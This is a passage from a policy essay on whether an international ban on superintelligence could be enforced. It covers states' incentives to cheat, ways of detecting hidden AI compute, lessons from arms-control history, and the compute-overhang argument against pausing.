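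*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that the developers who cheat on a treaty would tend to be the most reckless, since they would be willing to skip any precaution to finish first. Secrecy would make this worse, because a covert project could not ask outsiders to check its work. But a covert project might also be small and slow, and a reckless developer who never reaches superintelligence does less harm than a fairly careful one who does. The danger depends on whether a state has enough to gain from cheating to run a large covert project.

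### What a state would gain by cheating

The Internet Governance Project thinks that the military and business advantages would give every state a strong incentive to break an agreement. The strength of that incentive depends on what the state believes it is building.

Suppose that a government values winning the race to superintelligence at 10, compared with 0 for continuing to obey the ban, and that a catastrophe would cost it 100. If it thinks the risk of catastrophe is 5%, a secret project that nobody discovers is worth:

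0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

The government gains by cheating. Now suppose it also sees a 50% chance that other countries will catch it, stop the project and impose a penalty worth 5:

0.5 × 4.5 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.25

Cheating is no longer worthwhile, but only by a small margin. If the government instead thinks the risk of catastrophe is 50%, the project's expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, even if nobody detects it.

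More generally, if the risk of catastrophe is *p* and the chance of being caught is *q*, the project is worth (1 − *q*) × [10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*] − 5 × *q*. With no chance of being caught, a government breaks even at a risk of 10/110, or about 9%. A government that thinks the risk is higher than that has reason to stop even without inspections, but one that thinks it is lower will stop only if inspectors are likely enough to catch it.

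Published estimates of the risk fall on both sides of this line. PauseAI reports a median of 5% and a mean of 14% among AI researchers, and an average of 30% among AI safety researchers, whose individual answers range from 2% to 97%. In the *Doom Debates* transcript *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (Shapira), Ball put the chance that AI would take control and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments did not regulate AI. The two men define the risk somewhat differently, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap between their estimates.

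| Source of the estimate | Risk of catastrophe | Value of a project nobody discovers | Chance of being caught that would deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.01% | 10.0 | 67% |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | 4.5 | 47% |
| AI researchers, mean | 14% | −5.4 | none needed |
| AI safety researchers, average | 30% | −23 | none needed |
| Tegmark, without regulation | 90% | −89 | none needed |

The payoffs are invented, and the risk needed to stop a government from cheating depends on them. If a catastrophe were valued at −1,000 instead of −100, a 1% risk would be enough. If it stayed at −100 but the government valued winning at 50, the risk would have to be about 33%.

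The calculation also assumes that everyone else obeys. Suppose that the government would lose 20 if a rival finished first, that the rival's system would be just as dangerous as its own, and that the government would win the race if it entered. At a 30% risk of catastrophe, the government would do better to build superintelligence if it thought the rival was more than about 52% likely to build it if the government did not. At a 90% risk, that threshold would be about 97%. A government that fears the technology will therefore hold back only if it also trusts the others to stop, so inspections have to reassure members that the others are complying as well as detect violations.

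AI companies already seem to behave this way. Tegmark pointed out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a risk of 15 to 25%. With the payoffs above, even 15% would make building superintelligence a bad bet, yet Anthropic continues. One explanation is that Anthropic places a higher value on success than the one used in the example. Another is competition. In June the company said that without global coordination, companies and governments have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure. If competition is the main reason, a ban that verifiably stopped Anthropic's rivals would remove that reason to continue.

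*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that no rational government would pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. Countries normally keep agreements partly because they will have to deal with one another again, but the first to reach superintelligence might never need to. The essay adds that a government cannot reliably estimate how likely its rivals are to cheat, so it should choose the action it would regret least in the worst case. Cheating may bring sanctions or an attack, which the government could survive, while pausing may let a rival dominate it forever.

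This leaves out the case in which the cheat's own system causes the catastrophe. In the example, a government that pauses while a rival safely wins ends up 30 worse off than if it had won itself. A government that builds a catastrophic system while everyone else obeys ends up 100 worse off than if it had paused. With that case included, pausing is the better choice under the essay's own rule. A reader similarly objected that the cheat loses too, and the author accepted that the model assumes winning is worth something. So the argument does depend on how dangerous a government thinks superintelligence is.

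### Whether leaders would share the same fears

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the objection that some countries would cheat in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that leaders who understood the threat would have no incentive to rush ahead and would want to help enforce a treaty to save their own lives. They think critics are imagining a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They grant that a reckless state might take that bet, but they think those odds are badly wrong.

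The argument holds if leaders accept its premise. But 5% is also PauseAI's figure for the median AI researcher, so the mistaken leader they describe would hold an ordinary view among experts. Ball, whose estimate is far lower, helped write the American government's AI policy. Advocates may be right that these people are wrong, but a treaty has to work given what governments actually believe.

Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons in war, because it knows that nobody would win. This shows that even a very isolated government avoids obvious suicide. But North Korea did build the weapons, since having them seemed useful and fairly safe. Advocates of a ban believe that just building superintelligence would be suicidal. For the same caution to stop a leader from building it, the leader would have to see building it as like firing a nuclear missile,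 and many would probably see it as like owning one.

Tegmark distinguishes a race for dominance, which a country wins with AI tools it can control, from a "suicide race" to release something nobody can control. He is optimistic about China, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party likes control too much to let a company build anything that might overthrow it. According to Tegmark, Elon Musk told senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country, and China introduced its first AI regulations within a month. PauseAI says that China was the only country to mention a possible pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI safety.

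The anecdote is second-hand, and the timing does not show that Musk's warning caused the rules. The Party could also fear losing control to a private company and still run a state programme, which it might trust itself to supervise. Tegmark's argument therefore gives a good reason to think that China would negotiate, but a weaker reason to think that it would never cheat.

Leaders may also weigh the risk differently from the people they govern. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick have more to gain from early superintelligence, because it might extend their lives and they cannot wait for safer odds. The presidents of the United States and China are both over 70. Bostrom also notes that a grandparent might still prefer a delay for the sake of a grandchild, and that some people might want to hurry for glory, profit or influence. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish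 actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. A leader's wish to live is therefore a less reliable safeguard than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

A treaty might also attract members who don't share its premise that superintelligence is dangerous. Under the Scher draft, joining is the normal way to obtain AI chips, so some governments would sign for the chips. These governments would fear superintelligence least and so have the most reason to cheat. Even if a government signed out of fear, a long period without a disaster might persuade its successors that the danger had been exaggerated.

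Success in safety research could have the same effect. If researchers reduced the risk from 30% to 5%, the value of a secret project in the example above would rise from −23 to 4.5. Governments would then be most tempted to cheat shortly before they could agree to lift the ban, so they might need to strengthen inspections as the technology became safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some leaders will disagree with them, so they don't rely entirely on shared beliefs. They want a coalition of major powers to warn that it would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives. If diplomacy failed to stop an illegal data centre in North Korea, Yudkowsky would want the United States and China to destroy it with conventional weapons, despite the risk of nuclear retaliation, which he thinks is unlikely.

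A severe penalty can make up for weak monitoring. A government that puts the risk at 5% would be deterred by a 10% chance of being caught if the penalty were just over four times the value of winning. The coalition could probably threaten North Korea with a penalty that severe. The Internet Governance Project objects that nobody could force a sufficiently large and powerful state to comply, even after reliably detecting a violation. If the United States and China could credibly threaten each other with a penalty of at most half the value of winning, inspectors would need to catch a secret project about half the time.

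## Whether a secret project could be detected

Inspectors' chances of catching a secret project at least half the time depend largely on its size. A state might train a model as large as the leading legal ones, run small experiments to find better methods, or use existing models for forbidden research. A large training run takes thousands of times as many chips as a small experiment, so evidence that inspectors would notice the training run is little reason to think they would notice the experiment.

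### What a secret project would need

A frontier-scale training run is the easiest of these projects to detect. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts by themselves and about 150 megawatts with the servers and network around them. Such a cluster also needs frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have a fault every half hour, and technicians have to fix many of these by hand. David Luan suggested that fewer than 150 researchers could develop a frontier model, but with builders, technicians and guards, the project would probably involve several hundred people.

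A research cluster can be tiny by comparison. About half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, which draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size. Research teams can also be small, as with the eight people who wrote the transformer paper.

Secretly running an existing model takes little hardware. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 700 gigabytes, so it fits on two eight-chip servers. The Scher draft would let anyone own that much hardware without inspection. Running thousands of AI systems as researchers at once would take far more chips, but the project might need hardly any human researchers. A state could download an open model or steal a better one, and Scher doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced government.

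The table shows what clusters between these extremes could do. It assumes, as before, that the chips do low-precision arithmetic at half their maximum speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about the size of the largest in 2025.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power | Time to train with 10²⁶ FLOP | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | 12 days | The power supply of a small city |
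| 10,000 | 10 MW | 4 months | Industrial cooling equipment on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 years | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 32 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Each cluster would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundredth of the time it needs for 10²⁶, so even 100 chips could break the limit in about four months. That would not necessarily be dangerous, since even a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would roughly reproduce the best models of 2025, which most proposals would still let people use. To be dangerous, a secret project would have to go beyond those models by training for longer or finding better methods. The 10,000-chip cluster is the most worrying, because it could do a large run within months and a determined state might be able to hide it.

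### Looking for the buildings

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips in monitored sites, keeping new chips from going anywhere else, and finding existing undeclared chips. They conclude that finding undeclared chips fails first as a violation requires fewer chips.

Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every one above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Cooling explains much of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 has rooftop equipment that looks the same as a supermarket's.

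Secret data centres can also be hard to identify from electricity records. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load all day, and a 0.1 MW cluster is one customer among millions of ordinary businesses.

These results assume that the owner is not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. Their 10 MW figure is based on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

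Teague and colleagues examined in detail whether a project could be hidden on the seabed. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney for two years, and they failed about an eighth as often as servers on land. Cooling and power would not be serious obstacles to a much larger site, but repairs would be, since nobody can replace a faulty connection without raising the capsule. Sensors would probably not detect the heat of a working site in deep water, but its construction would be hard to hide. Building the capsules takes the same skill as building full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can do, and about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would be more likely to hide a project underground or in a site disguised as a factory.

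A site on land is probably also easiest to notice during construction. A state that planned to cheat could finish the building before signing, so inspectors would want to study old satellite images as well as new ones. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, would also use customs records of imported components. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends watching purchases of data-centre equipment and comparing declared buildings with their plans to find any rooms the plans leave out.

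### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret buildings, mainly because so few companies make the chips. Tracking is still far from complete. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific facilities. Of the 4.5 million chips it could not trace to a company, it attributes 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Most of these chips probably belong to small companies that nobody has asked about their holdings, and a treaty would require the owners to answer.

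Smuggling makes the count harder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a median of 660,000. Smugglers hid these chips from American officials but not necessarily from Beijing, which could declare them under a treaty. Still, the estimate shows that sellers' records can miss a large share of a country's chips. But indictments and press reports had already documented nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, a little under half of the median, so even smugglers left a good deal of evidence.

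Outsiders could not detect a secret cluster by estimating a country's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two independent studies both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but describes the figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 4% of that total, well within the margin of error. To find out whether it existed, inspectors would have to account for individual chips.

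The most optimistic figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose Plan A would have the United States and China develop AI slowly under joint supervision. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The group thinks that if China hid the other 1.5%, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. On ChinaTalk's figure, 1.5% would be about 42,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about four weeks. But one large run is only a small part of a secret project's work, and the project would have far less compute than today's leading companies.

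A decade is less reassuring under a ban than under Plan A, because in Plan A legal development continues and a small secret project has to overtake much larger legal ones. Under a ban, the legal frontier stops advancing, so a secret project pulls ahead as soon as it makes any progress. Scher and colleagues also think a halt may have to last decades.

### Training spread over many sites

A state could spread its chips across different sites. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, several clusters of around 5,000 chips might carry out a large training run together. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres too, because a rule that applied only to very large ones would miss these clusters.

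The main technical obstacle to training across several sites is the speed of the connections between them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that the Scher draft uses a limit of 25 gigabits per second to stop unmonitored clusters from joining up. Few homes or offices have connections that fast, so people would not break the rule by accident. Better training methods could reduce the data that sites have to exchange, so Scher suggests that a treaty might prohibit research on decentralised training, even if that research would not make models more capable.

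MIRI thinks an operation of this kind would be highly unlikely to stay secret. One reason to agree is that more sites mean more landlords, technicians and electricity bills that could reveal the project. If a project had 20 sites and each had a 5% chance of discovery in a year, the chance that inspectors would find at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Those numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each site's chance of discovery is independent of the others. Inspectors who found one site might then trace its staff, suppliers or network traffic to the others.

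### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the fullest account of how the various methods might fit together. They describe six layers, three technical and three that depend on people:

1. Security features inside a chip could make it sign a record of the programs it runs. This would give the most detailed picture of any layer, but researchers working alone on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips.
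2. Network taps could copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors could compare it with the work that the owner declared. Engineers still have to show that they can recognise the work reliably from such a sample.
3. Sensors could measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Chips that draw more power than the declared work needs may be doing something else, but small violations would disappear in the margin of error.
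4. Whistleblower programmes can reveal any kind of violation, including a hidden site. They depend on how many people know about it and how loyal those people are.
5. Interviews can expose stories that do not match, unless the people involved lie well.
6. National intelligence agencies can use informants, hacking and intercepted messages without the suspect's permission. Other countries cannot easily check what an agency says it has found.

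Each layer of verification has to establish that owners have described their work truthfully, that the work follows the rules, that declared chips aren't being used for anything else, and that nobody has a large hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so three excellent checks on declared chips are of little use if a state can hide other chips.

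The technical layers work best on declared chips. They could help with hidden ones if new chips stopped working without regular authorization, or if officials tracked every chip from factory to destruction. Neither measure would help much with chips that had already disappeared when the treaty began. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Governments would therefore rely mostly on sales records and on people to find older hidden chips.

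Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, but designed them to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They doubt that the layers that depend on people would work well against small-scale use of a frontier model, because it requires so few people. Their analysis is therefore good evidence that governments could eventually detect a secret training run, but not that they could detect a small research group.

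The monitoring hardware is also unfinished. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special monitoring devices and building a data centre that both sides trust. Until then, governments would have to rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary physical inspections.

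### Whistleblowers and spies

Scher concludes that data centres unknown to the authorities are the hardest problem in enforcing a research ban. A state could use them to test ideas and to run AI systems that generate new ones. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, both of which already exist, to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects.

Scher models the rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government hiding its own project would not collect penalties from itself, so other treaty members would have to fund the rewards. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter more than money to people whose government might imprison them. He would like leaders to tell officials publicly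 that secret AI work is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. In 1973 the CIA director, James Schlesinger, similarly ordered employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter.

Intelligence agencies could watch for unexplained job changes among known experts and for unusual rentals of chips. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring satellites and similar equipment, and an AI treaty could include the same rule. Scher also lists lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. He thinks AI research would be harder to find than past weapons programmes because it leaves so few physical traces.

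The Manhattan Project leaked, which is a reason to expect that other large secret projects would too. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb and information about enriching uranium, mostly for ideological reasons rather than for money. Someone who believed that a secret project could kill everyone would have an even stronger motive to talk. But the spies probably helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner. A whistleblower who sent evidence to a rival government might likewise prompt it to start its own project, so a treaty would need a channel that passes on news of a violation but not the technical details.

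A secret project will have fewer potential informants if AI systems take over the research. If it employed ten people and thousands of AI agents instead of 500 people, only ten people might talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements, and describes this as probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work. This might stop a careless user, but a state with its own copy of a model could try to train the refusal out of it.

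### Adding up weak clues

Several weak detection methods can be strong together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose governments have four channels: sales records, power and satellite data, whistleblowers, and intelligence agencies. If each independently has a 20% chance per year of finding a particular project, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, within a year and 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%, within three years. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

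If the channels all succeed or fail together, four are no better than one, and the chance of detection is only 20% in a year and 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, in three. The table shows the same calculation for weaker channels.

| Yearly chance for each channel | One year, independent | Three years, independent | Three years, all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 93% | 49% |
| 10% | 34% | 72% | 27% |
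| 5% | 19% | 46% | 14% |

In the earlier example, a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 5% would obey the ban only if it faced at least a 47% chance of being caught. Four independent detection channels, each with a 20% chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, would deter it from a project that took a year. If the channels all tended to fail together, they would deter it only from a project that took at least about three years.

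A competent security service would probably weaken some of Baker and colleagues' six layers of detection more than others. It would screen the staff, watch them for disloyalty and coach them for interviews, which would weaken three layers at once, but it would have less influence over a foreign manufacturer's old sales records. Some states may also be able to hide a project from every method of detection. If there were a 50% chance of that, the chance of finding the project could never exceed 50%, however many years the inspectors had.

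### Cheating that outsiders missed

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty, which took effect in 1975, banned biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme to tens of thousands of employees, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

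The Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, suggests that whistleblowers are an unreliable way to detect a secret project. It produced one such defector in 14 years, which implies a yearly chance of around 7%, although a single case from a closed society is a very rough guide. A large AI project would leave better physical evidence, because a state has to buy or make every chip and find 150 MW to run 100,000 of them, whereas a biological weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory and grow its stock from a small sample. A small research cluster, however, would be easier to hide than Biopreparat was. The rest of the world survived years of undetected Soviet violations because the programme never gave the country a decisive advantage, but advocates of a ban do not expect the world to survive one successful attempt at superintelligence.

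Nuclear safeguards have a mixed record of detecting secret programmes. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre but missed a large secret weapons programme, part of it at the same site. Their job was to check declared material, and they had little power to look elsewhere. In 1992, samples taken by inspectors showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused further inspections, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. In Iran, an opposition group revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed its purpose. In these cases, inspectors did best when they could take samples or when someone told them where to go.

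AI inspectors would have no equivalent of the samples that nuclear inspectors collect. Uranium and plutonium leave particles that laboratories can identify years later, but a chip need not keep any trace of what it computed. However, a large data centre may use more power than a small enrichment plant and is harder to bury. Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how much missing material matters, because the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough that a country could have made a bomb. Nobody can give a comparable number of chips for superintelligence, and better algorithms would keep reducing that number.

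### False accusations and unused inspections

Governments can also wrongly conclude that a country is committing violations. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned the next month, carried out hundreds of inspections and found no stockpiles, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret without keeping proper records, so it could not prove that they were gone.

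A government that lost track of some of its chips could be in the same position, and about a million chips may have no known owner. Inspectors could settle a specific accusation about a large AI site more easily than one about germs, because 10,000 chips are harder to hide than germs that fit in a refrigerator. But if a few dozen chips are enough to be dangerous, no search can completely rule out a secret project. A frightened rival would then have a reason to attack on weak evidence, and the draft treaties let members strike before the council has reviewed the case.

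Short-notice inspections are supposed to resolve such suspicions. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand one at any site in another member state. The host may not refuse, and the treaty's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. As Scher notes, no country has ever used this power. Britain did not use it even in 2018, when it accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent. A country that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish, and it encourages the accused country to demand one in return.

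The Scher draft's version looks even less likely to work between great powers, because the United States or China could veto an inspection. Inspections that did happen would be more informative than visits to chemical laboratories, which chemists can clean before inspectors arrive. Nobody can empty a 10,000-chip data centre in 24 hours, although a few servers could be removed in that time. Governments may have tolerated their doubts about chemical weapons because a few kilograms of nerve agent can kill many people but do not change the balance of power between states. They would find it harder to tolerate the same doubts about superintelligence.

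The 1963 dispute over a nuclear test ban shows how difficult it is to agree on the number of inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each side's number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

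Khrushchev's fear of espionage would apply at least as strongly to data centres, which hold commercial and military secrets. Daley argues that making AI verification better at detecting violations can also make it reveal more about everything else on the chips. Inspectors in 1963 at least had a signal to investigate, since a large explosion shakes instruments thousands of kilometres away, but secret training produces no such signal. A few secret tests would also have made little difference between two countries that already had thousands of warheads, so both could tolerate some uncertainty.

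The number of false alarms could be much larger for AI. If a search of the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW wrongly flagged 1% of them, there would be 100 to 300 false alarms. The Scher draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections per country each year, nearly three times what Washington wanted in 1963. If 100 of the false alarms were in one country, inspectors would need five years to clear them.

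## The argument that lifting a ban would release a compute overhang

Suppose that the inspections work, nobody cheats, and governments eventually agree to lift the ban. Critics think that a successful ban would become dangerous at exactly this point. They reason as follows:

1. The ban limits the size of training runs.
2. Factories go on making chips and researchers go on finding better methods, so the gap between what developers could train and what the law allows widens every year.
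3. Governments remove the limit, and developers start using all the accumulated chips and methods.
4. Capability rises in months by as much as it would otherwise have risen in years. Developers have less time to find the faults in one model before they build a much stronger one.

The unused chips are the compute overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines the term more broadly, as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were free to do so.

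A country that abandoned a treaty could release the overhang too. A data centre that needed 12 days for a frontier-scale training run when the ban began would need only two if its computing capacity had since grown sixfold.

### The 2023 debate

The argument became prominent after the open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause. That autumn a group of forecasters and AI safety researchers debated pausing, and Scott Alexander summarised the result. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Alexander explained that one reason was the overhang, since hardware would keep improving during the pause and AI would then advance in one giant jump as companies rushed to use it. Gradual progress seemed safer because developers can correct mistakes in fairly simple systems before they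 build complicated ones.

Nora Belrose gave the fullest version of this argument. She thinks a fast takeoff, in which one or a few systems suddenly become far more capable, accounts for almost all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Misaligned AI has goals its developers did not intend. When progress is slow, developers can use well-tested models to help check the next, slightly stronger ones, but a sudden jump in capability disrupts this process. Belrose expects slow progress by default, since each increase in training compute brings a smaller improvement than the last. In her view, a pause could therefore create a danger that would otherwise be unlikely.

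She also expected any realistic pause to leave hardware research alone, because consumer electronics and many sciences use the same kinds of chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Belrose accepted that governments could lift a pause gradually, but pointed out that the hardware available to developers would still improve faster during the phase-out than without a pause. She is right, but a somewhat faster rise over several years would be a much smaller problem than a sudden jump.

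### A two-year ban in numbers

Belrose's figures cover only the falling price of computing, but the world also spends more on chips every year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026, the combined effect is that the chips sold in one quarter have about 2.5 times the total computing power of those sold a year earlier. Epoch AI puts the annual growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold and sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, equal to a tenth of all the AI computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

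While sales follow this trend, the total stock of chips also grows about 2.5 times a year. If production continued on trend during a two-year ban, the stock would grow to about 6.25 times its initial size (2.5²).

Production would probably grow more slowly if companies could not train larger models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so if spending stayed flat, the world would still buy 1.3 times as much computing power each year as the year before. Annual sales would then grow 1.7 times (1.3²) over two years. The total stock would grow about 3.4 times, because annual sales are now about as large as all previous sales combined. For the stock to grow only 1.7 times, sales would have to fall by about 70% as soon as the ban began. If governments capped the stock and let owners only replace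 broken chips, it would not grow at all.

Better methods multiply the effective compute that a given set of chips provides. The table first assumes that methods improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues do, and then that restrictions slow research to a tenth of that rate on a logarithmic scale. It also converts each result into months of ordinary progress. Without a ban, training compute might continue to grow about fivefold a year, as Epoch AI finds it has since 2020. If methods also improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow about fifteenfold a year.

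| What happens to chips during the two years | Growth in the stock | Effective compute if research continues | Effective compute if research slows to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production continues on trend | 6.25× | 56× (18 months of progress) | 7.8× (9 months) |
| Spending stays flat | 3.4× | 31× (15 months) | 4.2× (6 months) |
| Sales fall by 70% at once | 1.7× | 15× (12 months) | 2.1× (3 months) |
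| Governments cap the stock | 1× | 9× (10 months) | 1.2× (1 month) |

The calculation ignores chips that wear out and assumes that developers use the same share of the stock for training as before.

Without a ban, effective compute would have grown 15² = 225 times. Even in the worst case in the table, developers would be about six months behind where they would have been when the ban was lifted. They could make up some of the difference by moving chips from other work to training. Still, an overhang mostly undoes the delay from the ban and doesn't normally take AI beyond the level it would have reached anyway. The argument against a ban therefore has to be that the same progress is more dangerous when it comes late and fast.

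The table also shows that capping chips would not be enough. If the chip stock were frozen but research were unrestricted, two years of better methods would store up ten months of progress. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold improvement a year, which probably overstates progress under a ban, the two-year gain would be a hundredfold.

### Whether progress would catch up or merely resume

All the figures in the table assume that developers could use everything they had accumulated as soon as the ban ended. AI Impacts contrasts two simple models. In one, developers return to an underlying curve of progress as soon as the limit ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years and leaves no overhang. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not claim to know where.

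If somebody in 2018 had been given enough chips for a training run as large as GPT-4's, the resulting model would surely have been worse than GPT-4, though it is hard to say by how much. Part of the difference would have come from lacking methods invented later, and part from lacking experience. A company that attempts a run of 10²⁸ FLOP will do better if it finished one of 10²⁷ the year before. Engineers have to learn how to keep a larger cluster working, and they can't do that while the law forbids them to use one.

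Progress also leads to more progress, because new models bring in revenue, attract investors and staff, produce data about how people use them, and help with research. A ban would weaken these effects, so AI Impacts considers a full catch-up even less realistic than the simple model implies.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in August 2023 and published in 2024, makes a similar case. During a pause, companies would invest less in designing chips, building factories and developing software for large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the delayed work has to happen in sequence, so it might take nearly as long after a pause as it would have without one. The essay cites the 2023 chip shortage as evidence that developers run into one bottleneck after another.

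The essay's reasoning is weaker for a ban that limits only training. The essay grants that a sharp jump would be less surprising if a pause held back a single input while everything else continued. Capping training runs but leaving chipmakers and researchers alone would come close to that. Companies would probably spend the time improving the software that lets models use other programs and building realistic environments for testing models. A stronger model could use both as soon as it was trained.

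Idle chips could matter for running models as well as training them. A reader of the AI Impacts analysis estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but needs only about eight to run. By that ratio, the cluster that trained a model could run more than 1,000 copies of it, and the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could run 2.5 million. So even if training resumed slowly, the first new model after a ban could start work in far more copies than any earlier model had. This was a fairly minor point in 2023, but it is more serious now that AI systems do a growing share of AI research, because the copies could help close the remaining gap.

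A cap on training would also let weaker companies catch up with the leaders, which AI Impacts counts as a separate drawback. When the cap ended, more companies would start from roughly the same place, and each would have less room to slow down for safety without falling behind.

### How much a fast rise would cost

Suppose that dangerous capability is two years of progress away when a two-year ban begins. Without the ban, safety researchers would have 24 months to work with steadily improving models. With it, they would have 24 months with existing models, followed by six months with improving ones if developers took that long to catch up. In that case, the ban would give researchers six more months in total but 18 fewer with improving models.

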